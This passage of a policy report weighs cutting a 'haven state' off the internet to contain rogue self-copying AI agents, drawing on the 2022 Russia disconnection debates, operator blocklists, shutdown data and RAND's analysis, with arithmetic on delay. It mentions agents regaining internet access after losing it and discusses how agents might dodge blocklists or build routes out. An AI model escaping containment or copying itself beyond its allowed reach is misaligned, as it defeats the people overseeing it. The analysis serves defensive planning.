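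The ruling also doesn't stop a government from acting. It concerned private creditors who wanted to take over a domain to recover a debt, under a law that tells courts to protect people who had no part in the wrong. An emergency order to contain rogue agents would have a different legal basis, and a court would weigh third parties' interests against a much greater harm than an unpaid judgment. RIPE NCC's neutrality is also limited. Ibrahim says that it carries out binding legal instructions from the competent authorities and restricts transfers of addresses where sanctions require it. Holen could refuse Ukraine partly because Ukraine had no authority over a Dutch association, but it would be harder to refuse the Dutch government.

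The restraint has also protected only whole countries, not individual websites. Murphy reported that the United States has seized .com, .net and .tv names from sites linked to Iran, apparently by ordering Verisign, the American company that runs those domains, to hand them over. Some of the sites soon moved to new names.

### Whether the argument covers rogue AI

All of this concerns punishment, persuasion or debt, whereas with rogue agents the problem would be the traffic itself. None of the statements from ICANN, RIPE NCC, the Internet Society or the civil society groups discusses a cut-off meant to stop harmful traffic. Campbell and Gahnberg write that politicising connectivity is a threat "regardless of the reason", which, taken literally, would cover rogue AI. But they consider only geopolitical reasons, and seem unlikely to have had a self-copying AI system in mind.

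Both disputes involved a small version of the problem. Fedorov's letter mentioned attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure, and in 1999 Serbian hackers were accused of attacking American government websites while the satellite link stayed up. But the public argument in both cases was about information and who should have access to it, not about whether disconnection might stop the attacks.

The opponents of disconnection had an easy choice in 2022, because they believed that Ukraine's measures would do lasting damage and achieve very little. Holen expected no immediate effect on traffic, and Campbell and Gahnberg called the shutdown of Russian root servers "completely ineffective". Opponents could therefore reject the measures without deciding how much harm a real benefit would justify. If a cut-off could slow the spread of rogue agents enough for other countries to remove them, opponents would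 have to make that decision, and they said little in 2022 that would help them make it.

Some of the case still applies, because the trust argument depends on what other governments conclude from a cut-off, and they can't observe motives. They would see a coalition announce that dangerous agents were running in a country, probably based on intelligence it would not publish, and then disconnect that country. If the country was also a rival of the coalition's leading members, many governments would suspect a pretext. No neutral body exists that could confirm the claim, and one would have to work quickly to be useful. A nervous government could therefore draw much the same lesson from the cut-off as from a sanction, even though the purpose might be entirely different.

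A firm promise never to disconnect a country would also encourage governments to report rogue agents early. That benefit did not exist in 2022, because other countries did not need Russia to tell them about its invasion of Ukraine. They badly need early warning of rogue agents, and the government best placed to give it is the one on whose territory the agents are running. If that government expects to lose its connection when it admits that it cannot remove them, it has a strong reason to keep quiet. A credible promise of help without isolation would make it easier to admit the problem. The promise would not stop a government from sheltering the agents deliberately, and it would remove one of the threats that such a government faces.

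The humanitarian argument partly applies to containing rogue AI. Residents of a haven state would lose contact with relatives, foreign customers and much of the software they depend on. They would also lose warnings and security updates from abroad while rogue agents were running on their networks. But the claim that a cut-off strengthens a repressive government may not apply, because a haven state might be a democracy with weak institutions and many badly secured servers.

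ICANN's objection applies least well to rogue AI, because it depended on who was asking. Marby refused to act on one country's request about another. If a haven state's own authorities asked ICANN to suspend their country's domain, the request would at least come from the right party, though the suspension would do little to contain the agents. ICANN also objected that existing policy gave it no power to act, but policies can change. Domain Incite noted that Marby's letter would not prevent ICANN from retiring .su once its community had approved a procedure for doing so.

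Operators use the registry to find out where traffic comes from. Holen wrote in the letter that if RIPE NCC deleted Russia's entries, operators would find it harder to make "effective choices about who they should accept or block traffic from". That would be a serious loss to defenders trying to trace copies of rogue agents to particular networks, which is a good reason to leave the registry alone in an AI emergency. Holen also assumed that operators may refuse traffic they consider harmful. Some engineers had already begun to build on that idea in 2022, and Madory (2022) outlines their proposal to block only the networks and domain names of sanctioned bodies.

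## The case for narrow sanctions chosen by network operators

The engineers whose proposal Madory outlined published it on 10 March 2022 as an open letter, *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions*. They wanted operators to block particular Russian bodies and leave the rest of the country connected. The 36 signatories included a director of ICANN and a board member of RIPE NCC, the organisations that had just refused Ukraine's requests, as well as the chief executive of the exchange operator DE-CIX and three members of the European Parliament.

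The signatories agreed with much of the case against disconnection. They called cutting off a country's population "a disproportionate and inappropriate sanction", because it leaves people with only the information their own government provides. But they thought the internet community had a duty to consider each humanitarian crisis, and might conclude that a military or propaganda agency deserved a sanction. They said any sanction should have a goal set in advance, so that people could judge whether it worked, and should do as little other damage as possible. They also said governments should not force internet bodies to impose sanctions outside the community's own procedures.

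By these standards, the signatories found only one partial use for anything Ukraine had requested:

| Ukraine's request | Signatories' verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Remove .ru, .рф and .su | Ineffective |
| Revoke certificates | Moderately effective against propaganda sites; ineffective elsewhere, and likely to expose a bank's customers to fraud |
| Shut down root servers in Russia | Useless |
| Withdraw Russian addresses | Ineffective by itself |

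The letter was written quickly, which shows in its assessment of certificate revocation. The first version called revocation effective and easy to roll back. A later version downgraded it to moderately effective and noted that nobody can restore a revoked certificate, only issue a new one.

### How a shared blocklist works

The signatories preferred a blocklist like those operators already use against spam, malware and online fraud. The list's keeper announces the listed addresses over BGP to each subscriber, whose routers are set to discard traffic to them. The subscriber can also refuse any routes that a listed network announces. The keeper sends domain names in a separate feed to the subscriber's DNS servers, which return an error or a warning page when a user looks up a listed name. If the keeper deletes an entry, every subscribing network stops blocking it automatically, and networks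 that don't subscribe are unaffected throughout.

A blocklist can target a single website, whereas ICANN can act only on a whole country domain. A blocklist also leaves the official records of names and addresses unchanged. The signatories therefore thought it had all the advantages of withdrawing addresses or altering routing records, "without the drawbacks".

The only new part would be the body that decided what went on the list. The signatories imagined a small group, similar to the mailing lists on which engineers coordinate during attacks and outages. It would assess violations of international norms by a documented procedure and publish an entry only after reaching consensus. Bill Woodcock, a signatory who runs the non-profit Packet Clearing House, announced the plan to the North American Network Operators' Group, or NANOG. Woodcock (2022) told its mailing list in *The role of Internet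 governance in sanctions* that the feeds would be empty "99% of the time".

### Would a mechanism for sanctions invite more of them?

Operators on the NANOG list began objecting the same day. Randy Bush worried about engineers "setting ourselves up as legislature, police, judge, and jury", and asked whom they would ostracise next. Woodcock replied that operators already did this every day with spam, malware and phishing. He said that dozens of feeds existed, that none had become an authority, and that the new one would list only military and propaganda networks.

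The comparison with spam is weaker than Woodcock suggested. A member of the Internet Society's Estonian chapter pointed out in *Another proposal for "multistakeholder imposition of Internet sanctions" from Brussels/Hague* that fighting spam differs from fighting propaganda, and asked who would keep the list and whether it would end with the war. Operators agree about spam largely because it harms their own networks, and listing a spammer doesn't require taking a side in a war. In the NANOG discussion, Beckman (2022) called the terms "international norms" and "consensus-driven process" incredibly vague, and considered it a colossal mistake to "weaponize the Internet".

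Price (2022) raised the objection that matters most for a haven state. The signatories had admitted that the internet did not easily lend itself to sanctions, so Price asked how a framework for imposing them could do anything but increase disconnections. Woodcock had already claimed the opposite, writing that governments were trying to disconnect whole countries and that the proposal was meant to reduce this to as near zero as possible.

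Which of them was right depends on what would have happened without a list. ICANN and RIPE NCC had turned Ukraine down, which supports Price. But Cogent had announced, without any framework, that it was dropping its Russian customers. Badiei's *Sanctions and the Internet*, a report funded by RIPE NCC, also describes companies that go further than sanctions require. Some domain registries suspend any customer from a sanctioned country. A Pakistani carrier built cables to Iran but never used them, because its supplier refused to let the equipment carry traffic there. An accurate list might reduce this excess. It would not stop a company that wanted to leave a country altogether, and there is no evidence that a government set on full disconnection would settle for a list.

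Targets can also use a public list to learn what to evade. In *Censorship*, a message to a research group on human rights and internet protocols, Knodel (2022) argued that the list's keepers could be proportionate and accountable, but would then be ineffective. Knodel, then chief technology officer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, also expected that blocking the Russian military would give Russia an excuse to keep building its own internet. If so, even a narrow sanction could add to fragmentation.

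The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, would leave the decision to each operator. It strongly opposed Ukraine's requests, but it addressed the attacks on Ukrainian networks, which ICANN and RIPE NCC had largely left unaddressed. It noted that Ukrainian operators could block the Russian networks, addresses or domains responsible, and that operators elsewhere could choose to do the same. This would leave no common list for a government or pressure group to capture. But a small operator sees only its own traffic and has few people to investigate it, which is why operators subscribe to shared lists.

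*Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (Kristoff, Resing and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that networks had widely deployed the proposal or agreed on how to do so. The proposal's purpose had also changed by August 2022, when Woodcock presented the Internet Sanctions Project at DEF CON, a security conference. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Sanctions Impact Internet Operators*, the aim was now to give operators a machine-readable list of the people and bodies that governments had legally sanctioned. This would help operators who want to obey the law but can't tell which addresses a sanction covers. However, it gives the choice of targets back to governments, when the signatories had wanted the internet community to make it.

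### How evenly European networks blocked Russian media

Meanwhile, the European Union was delegating blocking on a large scale. On 1 March 2022 it banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from distributing content in the EU, and it later added other broadcasters. Internet providers had to block the outlets' websites. The EU's decisions named organisations but not domain names, so national regulators or the providers themselves had to work out what to block and how.

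Kristoff and colleagues measured the results in 2022 and 2023 by trying to look up and connect to the banned sites from five networks of test devices. Volunteers ran some of these, and others were in universities and data centres. In most experiments they also tested two unsanctioned sites to distinguish blocking from ordinary faults.

Compliance was slow and patchy. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media*, a summary by Müller, one of the researchers, reports that of the test points that ever showed blocking of RT's main site, 54% did so within a month and 77% within three. Those figures leave out networks that never blocked it, so overall compliance was lower. In separate tests, 45% of test points met at least one block on sites from the first round of sanctions, compared with 19% for the second round and 17% for the fourth. Providers within one country also differed. In Denmark, about 30%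 of queries for most of the banned domain names still got a valid answer.

Blocking was easy to get around. Most providers did it in their own DNS servers, so a user could switch to a public service such as Google's, which did not apply the sanctions. The outlets' content also moved to new domains. *Sanctions and infrastructural ideologies* (ten Oever, Perarnaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first copies of RT's German site were registered on 5 March, four days after the ban. Austrian providers blocked copies of the Spanish site, but Spanish providers did not. Sputnik changed its main domain in April 2023, and five months later few providers had blocked the new one.

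Some providers also kept blocking two streaming sites for a while after the sites had removed the banned channels and the German regulator had taken the sites off its list. Users often had no way to tell why a site didn't load, because only 32 of the 125 test points with DNS blocking showed a page saying that it was blocked.

The European case does not test the open letter's proposal directly, because providers there had a legal duty to block but no common list of what to block. A shared list would probably have removed much of the inconsistency. But if a legal duty left gaps this wide after eighteen months, a voluntary scheme could leave wider ones, unless operators believed the list protected their own networks.

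The sanctions seem to have done little to divide the internet. Ten Oever and colleagues point out that providers filtered only their own users' access, and that in June 2022 the EU exempted the payments needed to keep communications with Russia running. They consider it far-fetched to call this technical fragmentation, though they warn that it could normalise similar decisions against other countries. Although ten Oever had signed the open letter, neither study suggests that internet sanctions are very effective.

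### Whether a blocklist could contain rogue agents

A blocklist is in one respect better suited to rogue agents than to propaganda. Operators who objected to political sanctions already block machines that attack others, and an AI system that copies itself onto other people's servers is closer to malware than to a television channel. In *statement on infrastructure governance sanctions regime*, a reply on the RIPE mailing list, Karrenberg (2022) opposed the coordinated destruction of connectivity "for other than operational reasons", and stopping rogue agents would arguably be an operational reason. The list's maintainers would only have to determine whether a particular machine was running an agent, rather than assess violations of international norms.

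That may be very hard to establish. Whenever RT's content moved, somebody had to tell viewers where to find it, but agents need only find each other. Companies that rent servers to criminals give some idea of how a determined target behaves. After the United States sanctioned one such company, Aeza, the security company Silent Push saw blocks of Aeza's addresses begin moving to a different autonomous system on 20 July 2025. A list that named only Aeza's old network would have missed them, while a list of the addresses would still have worked. Agents that rented or broke into new computers would change their addresses as well, so the list would have to follow each machine.

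The letter's consensus procedure would also be too slow for rogue AI. Consensus is reasonable for sanctioning an army, whose networks will probably still be there a month later, but OpenAI's agents regained internet access within days of losing it. A list of rogue agents would have to work like a spam list, with entries added automatically and errors corrected afterwards. Karrenberg warned against changing the internet's infrastructure "at a time when emotions run high", which is a good reason to agree on the rules for such a list before an emergency.

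Automatic entries would sometimes block the wrong people. Many services can share one address, and Kristoff and colleagues suggest this may be why few European providers blocked by address. If an agent had taken over a hospital's server, whoever maintains the list would have to choose between blocking the hospital and leaving the agent connected.

Knodel's objection to publishing the list matters less for an agent already on it, because the agent will notice when its connections fail. But a public list would also show that agent which of its other machines nobody had found.

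Gaps in coverage would do more damage than they did in Europe. A broadcaster blocked by half of all networks may lose half its audience, but an agent needs only one open network to copy itself abroad. It could then reach the other networks from an unlisted address. A voluntary list might still slow the spread enough for copies abroad to be removed as fast as they appear.

In a haven state, agents could keep moving between domestic networks, and the list might grow to cover so much of the country that the list's subscribers had more or less disconnected it without anyone having decided to. Even then, a company or university that cleared the agents from its own machines could get off the list without waiting for the rest of the country. That would give it a reason to remove them even if its government would not. Under a national cut-off, it would stay disconnected whatever it did.

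## The case that governments are dividing the internet anyway

Governments already interrupt the internet to stop protests, hide violence and prevent cheating in exams, and some are building networks they can seal off. If domestic motives like these are dividing the internet, a sceptic could argue that isolating one haven state would add little to the division. The sceptic would be replying both to people who oppose disconnecting a country and to people who prefer a blocklist, since both groups think a cut-off would damage a global internet worth protecting. Nobody seems to have made this argument about rogue AI specifically. Milton Mueller and Blayne Haggart come closest, but they were writing about sovereignty and regulation, and neither recommends cutting anyone off.

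### Alignment and the banking comparison

Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote *Will the Internet Fragment?* in 2017. In a short summary of the book, *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think*, he argues that the internet has always been fragmented in one sense, because each autonomous system decides which networks it connects to and what traffic it accepts. In another sense, he argues, it will never fragment, because these systems all use the same basic protocol, IP, to address and move data. A network that abandoned IP could no longer communicate with the others, and Mueller thinks this is why every attempt at a technical break has failed.

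Mueller argues that what people call fragmentation is mostly "alignment", the attempt to make control over networks match national borders. Governments filter content to fit local law, require companies to store data at home, keep domestic traffic inside the country and favour local suppliers. He sees this pressure in Germany, Brazil and the United States as well as in authoritarian states. Newer evidence supports his point about democracies. In *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, a report for the campaign group Freedom House, Vesteinsson (2026) found that 10 of 38 countries had proposed, passed or introduced age checks for social media or other non-pornographic content by June 2026.

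In a later speech, Mueller (2020) described a "jurisdictional paradox" in which states want both full sovereignty over their networks and a global connection, but can't have both. He thought no major economy, not even China or Russia, would willingly become a "digital island", because connection is worth too much to them.

If Mueller is right, the pressure to separate comes from the nature of states and would continue whether or not anyone ever isolated a country over rogue AI. But his reassurance depends on a narrow definition, in which the internet is fragmented only if parts of it use incompatible basic protocols. A haven state that had lost every foreign link would still use IP at home, so this would not be fragmentation by his definition, though it clearly would be by the one Drake and colleagues use. His argument that states value connection too much to leave also assumes that they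 can keep it, and a country cut off by outsiders would no longer have that reason to stay. Hill, in a largely admiring review, *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*, calls the book advocacy for a utopian form of governance, which is a reason for some caution about its claims on what states can achieve.

Haggart (2023) argues in *Don't Fear the Splinternet* that fears of a divided internet are overblown. In his view, people who call the internet inherently global are often defending light regulation and the dominance of a few American and Chinese platforms. Banking is just as global, yet banks operate under very different national rules. Canada's cautious rules helped its banks survive the 2008 financial crisis, and Haggart notes that such differences can stop trouble in one country from spreading to others. He wants the internet to have similarly varied national rules that still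 work together.

Haggart is defending countries that want to regulate social media rather than leave the network. In banking, the equivalent of disconnecting a country from outside would be shutting its banks out of international payments, which is very different from letting it set its own rules for them. His argument does help the sceptic in one way, because if a cut-off led other governments to regulate their networks more but keep them connected, some of what opponents fear might not be harmful.

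### How often governments cut access, and why

Access Now, the digital rights group that wrote to President Biden in 2022, has tracked internet shutdowns since 2016. Its latest annual report, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), records at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. In 2016, only 28 countries had one, according to The Wire. All but 18 of the 2025 shutdowns came from inside the affected country, usually from its government.

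Of these shutdowns, 125 happened during conflict, 64 during protests and political instability, 12 during elections and 11 during exams, with some overlap. Outside India, where the law requires officials to publish their orders, governments acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns during protests. When they did, they cited national security or public safety. Elsewhere, the Taliban wanted to "curb immorality", and Papua New Guinea blocked Facebook for two days over misinformation and pornography. None of these governments needed another country's disconnection to justify its actions.

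The total mixes very different events, though, counting TikTok's 14 hours offline in the United States alongside national blackouts. Rosson and Anthonio also treat each exam period as one shutdown, so Iraq's six exam shutdowns in 2025 cover 36 nationwide interruptions and 16 more in the Kurdistan region. They count 11 exam shutdowns worldwide that year. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), which uses a separate dataset, lists 59, up from 17 in 2019.

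Most shutdowns are also short. In the Internet Society's data, 71% lasted a day or less and 95% ended within 30 days. A government that turns off the internet for two hours during an exam isn't preparing to do without it. Shutdown counts are therefore good evidence that governments readily interrupt access, but much weaker evidence that the internet is fragmenting. Long-running blocks are better evidence of fragmentation, such as China's blocks on Google, Facebook and other foreign services, which had been in place for at least seven years by the end of 2025.

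### Iran's blackouts in 2026

Iran went much further. On 8 January 2026 its government cut internet access during nationwide protests, while its forces killed thousands of people. Traffic stayed near zero for most of the next 20 days. A second blackout began on 28 February, the day the United States and Israel started bombing the country, and lasted until 26 May. Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries traffic for many websites, saw Iranian traffic fall to well under 1% of its earlier level. The monitoring group NetBlocks, quoted in UPI's *Iran's Internet restored for some after 88 days of blackout*, called this blackout the longest nationwide shutdown in modern history. The Internet Society's data include one that lasted 102 days, so the record depends on what counts as a shutdown.

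Iran stayed in the shared address system, however. Cloudflare found that the country's networks kept announcing most of their older IPv4 addresses throughout both blackouts, although their newer IPv6 addresses had almost vanished in January. Foreign networks therefore still had routes into Iran, but hardly any data travelled along them. Cloudflare inferred that the government had stopped the traffic by filtering it or by admitting only approved connections.

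Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) describes how some Iranians stayed online, using special SIM cards for approved users or a paid service called Internet Pro. Internet Pro cost five times as much as an ordinary connection, according to Vesteinsson. This fits Mueller's account well, because the government wanted to control the population's access while keeping the benefits of a global connection for people it trusted.

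Iran's motives were less purely domestic than the sceptic's argument requires. ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) points out that the restrictions began with the protests, before the war. But the longer blackout started on the day of a foreign attack, and the authorities called it a military imperative, according to Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Filterwatch doubts that justification. The communications minister said that about 500 communications sites had come under attack during the war, and Filterwatch takes this to mean that cyberattacks continued during the blackout. However, there might have been more attacks without it.

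Iran's government evidently wants to remain able to cut off the internet. In September a deputy communications minister reportedly said that if Starlink's satellite internet spread widely, officials could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, found the remark in posts on X.

### Russia's gradual separation

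Russia's separation has been slower. D'Ortona, Lehne and Zhuang (2026), in *Towards a Russian Internet?*, a study from June 2026, compared three datasets with different weaknesses:

| Dataset | What it records | Main weakness | Result for Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STOP, from Access Now | Shutdowns that researchers can trace to a deliberate decision | Misses cases where nobody can establish intent | Sharp rise from 2021, faster after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine |
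| IODA, from Georgia Tech | Unusual drops in connectivity, whatever the cause | Cannot tell a shutdown from an accident or war damage | About 100 times as many events as STOP, with large increases in 2024 and 2025 |
| OONI, from volunteers' tests | Signs that a network is blocking websites or apps | Uneven coverage over time | Clear rise for both websites and messaging apps since the start of 2022 |

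All three counts rise, so the trend is unlikely to come from one group's way of counting. But the gap between STOP and IODA shows how uncertain the number of shutdowns is. Rosson and Anthonio include only 17 shutdowns that the Russian authorities imposed within Russia in 2025, and are still trying to verify the hundreds or thousands of disruptions their partners reported.

D'Ortona and colleagues attribute the rise to a change in how Russia censors. In 2018 its regulator tried to stop the messaging app Telegram by blocking millions of Amazon and Google cloud addresses. Many unrelated services failed, but Telegram kept working. The 2019 sovereign internet law required providers to install equipment that lets the state filter and reroute traffic centrally. When the regulator banned the Human Rights Watch website in April 2022, users of several networks lost access at the same time.

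D'Ortona and colleagues give mostly domestic reasons for this. A government that controls the internet tightly harms its economy and loses information about how its own officials behave. In their view, Russia tightened control anyway because it wanted to manage what the public heard about a long and costly war. Some Russians were still following other accounts. OSW's *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025) cites estimates that independent media regularly reached 6% to 9% of Russian adults in 2023.

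The law and the first equipment came before Cogent and other foreign companies withdrew in 2022, so the withdrawals cannot have caused either. The cause of the steeper rise afterwards is much less clear, because the invasion, wartime censorship, sanctions and the withdrawals all came within a few weeks. The study describes the trend but does not separate their effects.

Russian officials justified the mobile shutdowns of 2025 as a defence against Ukrainian drones, although many took place in areas that drones had not attacked. Re: Russia (2025), an analysis site, argues that security cannot explain the scale of the shutdowns, and that the authorities then offered lists of permitted websites as a remedy for chaos they had created. Vesteinsson reports that in November 2025 the government also adopted rules that named "external information influences" as a threat to the Russian internet. Such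 a government can cite a foreign threat whether or not anyone tries to cut its country off the internet.

### Whether one more push would matter

Governments already restrict the internet without outside help, but an outside push could still do harm. The shutdown counts contain no case of a coalition cutting off an entire country, so nobody can use them to estimate what would follow. A modest effect would also be hard to detect in the counts, because Myanmar alone accounted for 95 of the 313 shutdowns in 2025, and a turn in its civil war could change the world total more than the precedent would.

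Foreign pressure can also lead a government to cut its own country's connections. In June 2025 Thai authorities warned that they would cut power and internet service to Cambodia to fight scam call centres there. Days later, Cambodia cut the connections it received from Thai providers, which Rosson and Anthonio record as its first shutdown. The two countries were in a border dispute at the time, so the threat may not have been the main reason. But the case resembles that of a haven state more closely than anything else in their report, because a neighbour threatened to disconnect a country over criminals operating there and the country acted first. Mueller argues that, in a similar way but on a larger scale, American restrictions on Chinese technology companies pushed China towards making its own chips and mobile operating system.

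The sceptic's argument is strongest for government shutdowns, since a ruler who cuts off the whole country for an exam doesn't need the precedent of a cut-off to contain rogue AI. It is weaker for sovereign routing and rival governing bodies, because a government that shuts down its own internet, as Iran did, gives others, such as Brazil, no reason to fear that foreign carriers might disconnect them. A cut-off imposed by outsiders could give them that reason. Well over a hundred countries had no recorded shutdown in 2025, and their governments' reactions would matter more than those of Iran or Russia, which were already separating from the global internet.

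The norm against shutdowns has weakened since 2016, when the UN Human Rights Council condemned deliberate disruption of access. York (2026), in *Digital Hopes, Real Power*, describes shutdowns as once rare and now routine. But some institutions still enforce or defend the norm, so a cut-off could still damage it. In 2025 a West African regional court ruled Senegal's shutdowns unlawful, and Bangladesh's authorities proposed to ban shutdowns. India imposed 65 that year, its lowest number since 2017. UNESCO warned about shutdowns again in January 2026 (UN Geneva, 2026). Many governments still don't admit to shutdowns, perhaps because they expect criticism. A weakened norm could be easier to break than a secure one, especially if the governments that now defend it carried out the cut-off. Shutdown counts cannot show how close the norm is to breaking.

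An outside cut-off could also weaken officials who want to restore access in a government that already restricts it. In May 2026 an Iranian committee voted 9 to 2 to restore the internet, and a court then tried to suspend the committee. One of the president's deputies defended reconnection by publishing a poll in which only 8.2% of respondents wanted to keep the restrictions. If foreign governments had been cutting Iran off, the officials who wanted to reconnect would have had little to offer, and their opponents could have said that the country needed its own network.

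The claim that the precedent would have a small effect is much easier to defend than the claim that it would have none. It would have no effect only if governments ignored what happens to other countries' connections, and Cambodia apparently didn't ignore even a threat. A small effect is most plausible in countries that already have the equipment and the will to separate. But even a small effect would count against a cut-off whose benefit might also be small, and it could add up if many governments each moved a little further towards separation.

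Disconnecting one country might have a small effect on internet policy in a country like Kyrgyzstan. In July 2025 Kyrgyzstan's president gave a state-run company a one-year monopoly on international internet traffic, starting in August. When the year ended, the authorities proposed an extension. They needed no foreign example to create the monopoly, but if outsiders had disconnected a neighbouring country in the meantime, they could have justified making the monopoly permanent much more easily.

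## How much containment a cut-off would buy

Even a small push towards fragmenting the internet is hard to justify if the cut-off that causes it barely slows the rogue AI agents. Nobody has measured how much disconnection would slow them, but simple arithmetic can show what a cut-off would have to achieve, and several real disconnections suggest how complete one is likely to be.

### Delay and removal

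Suppose 1,000 copies of a rogue AI exist, 200 of them outside the haven state, and copies double every ten days. Outsiders then cut every link to it. The 200 copies abroad keep multiplying and reach 1,000 after 2.3 doublings, or 23 days, which is roughly the time the cut gains. In general, if copies double every T days, a perfect cut delays their growth by T × log₂(all copies ÷ copies outside).

The formula assumes that agents copy themselves equally fast everywhere, that computers abroad never run out, and that nobody removes any copies. It also assumes that the haven state's own servers are full, so without the cut-off every new copy made there would go abroad. If the agents still had room to spread inside the country, the cut-off would achieve less at first.

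Under the same assumptions, letting 5% of the exports through has the same effect as having another 5% of the haven state's copies already abroad. In the example, that means 240 copies abroad instead of 200, which shortens the delay from 23 days to 21.

| Share of copies already outside | Delay from a perfect cut | Delay if 5% of exports get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 66 days | 41 days |
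| 20% | 23 days | 21 days |
| 50% | 10 days | 9 days |
| 90% | 1.5 days | 1.4 days |

An early cut gains much more time, which fits Gruetzemacher's point that a system is most vulnerable just after it escapes. But an early cut also has to let less through, because copies that get past it are then the main source of copies abroad. The delay is proportional to the doubling time, so if copies doubled every day, a perfect cut made when a fifth of them were already outside the country would gain a little over two days. For comparison, OpenAI took about seven weeks to go from one team's first observations to a full investigation of agents on its own systems.

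A cut-off achieves more if other countries can remove copies. Suppose they clear 10% of the copies on their territory each day, while the haven state sends out 50 new ones. The number of copies abroad then settles at 500, where daily removals equal arrivals. A cut-off that stops 95% of the exports reduces arrivals to 2.5 a day, and the number eventually settles at 25. It would take about four weeks to fall from 500 to 50.

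Defenders could hardly match the effect of a cut-off by searching harder. If they find 10% of copies a day, a copy survives for ten days on average. To hold the number of copies at 25 without a cut-off, they would have to find copies within half a day on average.

This second calculation assumes that exports and the removal rate stay constant, that the cut does not hamper removal, and that copies abroad do not multiply. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If copies abroad doubled every ten days, they would grow by about 7% a day, leaving a net removal rate of about 3%. Their number would then settle at roughly 1,600 without the cut and 80 with it. If they doubled in less than about a week, they would outgrow the removals, and even a perfect cut would only delay them. A cut-off can greatly reduce the number of copies defenders face, but only if they can already remove copies faster than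 the copies multiply.

The 95% in these examples is the reduction in copies exported, not in cables or bandwidth. If one copy is a terabyte, sending out 50 a day takes about 4.6 gigabits per second. A country with a terabit per second of international capacity would still have 50 gigabits per second after losing 95% of it, more than ten times what the agents need. If the agents could take over all the remaining capacity, outsiders would have to remove about 99.98% of the original capacity to bring exports down to 2.5 copies a day. In practice the agents would compete with other traffic, so a smaller cut might be enough. Still, a cut that made the internet miserable for residents could leave the export of copies almost unchanged.

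### RAND's study of a global shutdown

Vermeer gives several reasons to doubt that anyone could make a cut that complete. The RAND paper, from November 2025, assesses three measures against a rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens catastrophe: high-altitude nuclear detonations, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics; a global internet shutdown; and AI tools that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computers. Vermeer chose them because the United States could conceivably carry them out alone and at short notice, with effects everywhere. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as segmenting a network or cutting power to data centres. It is a preliminary analysis of published work and mainly lists what would have to be true for each measure to succeed.

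For routing, the plan would be to make the largest backbone carriers withdraw all their routes at once. These carriers, called Tier 1 networks, reach the whole internet without paying anyone for transit. Vermeer thinks a simultaneous withdrawal would make nearly the entire internet unreachable, but only under three assumptions. The United States would have to control almost all of these carriers at once, the carriers would have to be able to stop routing quickly, and the AI would have to be unable to build fast routes through smaller networks. Vermeer considers the last assumption especially unrealistic for a highly capable system. Monitoring systems would also probably detect the withdrawals and might automatically reverse or filter them.

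Vermeer thinks shutting down the DNS root servers is more feasible, because all their operators are in the United States or allied countries. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but agents could still connect by numerical address.

The internet has more than 1,000 active physical exchange points, perhaps more than 1,500. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest, along with important groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most internet traffic and might isolate some regions entirely. The fastest routes would be lost first, which matters for agents that have to move large files. But traffic would shift to private links between networks, and Vermeer expects that even losing every exchange point would probably slow global traffic without halting it.

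None of the three methods would eradicate the AI, and after a routing shutdown people would have to organise that work without the internet.

Isolating a single country avoids part of this problem, because everyone else would stay online and could keep finding and removing copies. It also requires fewer carriers to cooperate, although some may be small or based in neighbouring states, where Washington may have no influence. The doubt about improvised routes remains, because agents abroad could help those inside find a way out.

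Vermeer concludes that existing technical measures are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and recommends planning with partners in advance so that they can respond locally, regionally and nationally. Isolating a haven state under an agreed plan could be one such response, although Vermeer does not discuss it.

### What happened when carriers left Russia

The nearest thing to a field test of a partial cut-off came in March 2022, when Western companies withdrew from Russia. Trusin and colleagues, citing CNN, write that the carriers Cogent and Lumen wanted to limit Russia's ability to launch cyberattacks, so the aim was partly containment. The measurements below show only whether Russian networks stayed connected, not whether attacks fell.

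The carriers disconnected less of Russia than the headlines suggested. On 3 March Cogent told its Russian customers that service would end at 5 p.m. GMT the next day. *Cogent and Lumen curtail operations in Russia* (Madory, 2022) reports that the mobile operator VEON and the backbone company Transtelecom lost their Cogent connections five minutes after the deadline. Rostelecom and MegaFon still had theirs three days later. Lumen, the largest foreign supplier of transit to Russia, announced on 7 March that it would stop selling new services there, which left most existing customers connected.

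Cogent's role even seemed to grow for Rostelecom. ThousandEyes' *Russia and the Global Internet* (2022) compared routing tables from 32 monitoring points and found that Cogent appeared as Rostelecom's direct link to the outside more than twice as often on 8 March as on 8 February.

*How Is Russia Connected To The Wider Internet?* (Aben, 2022) made a longer comparison, counting the Russian networks that gained or lost a direct connection to three large carriers between 1 February and 19 March. Cogent lost eight and gained none, and Lumen lost seven and gained two. But the Swedish carrier Arelion, which Aben does not list among those that had announced sanctions, lost 13 and gained six. Some of the changes at Cogent and Lumen may therefore have been ordinary turnover. In slides for a Dutch conference that May, Aben (2022) reported little evidence that carriers had acted on their statements.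 Transit contracts usually run for a year, so some of the effect may have come later.

The London exchange LINX acted more abruptly, suspending MegaFon and Rostelecom on the same day. Aben tracked the effect almost hour by hour using RIPE NCC's worldwide network of small measuring devices, which regularly trace the paths to chosen destinations. Aben selected paths that on 10 March had always reached their destination through MegaFon's port at LINX. At about 16:00 UTC the next day, most of them moved to other ports at LINX or to exchanges in Amsterdam and Frankfurt. Roughly a quarter still entered Russia through MegaFon, while the rest now used its competitors, including Rostelecom, despite its own suspension. The destinations stayed reachable throughout. MegaFon had some time to prepare, since it said it had already planned to leave LINX in 2022 and had begun to move its traffic, according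 to Data Center Dynamics.

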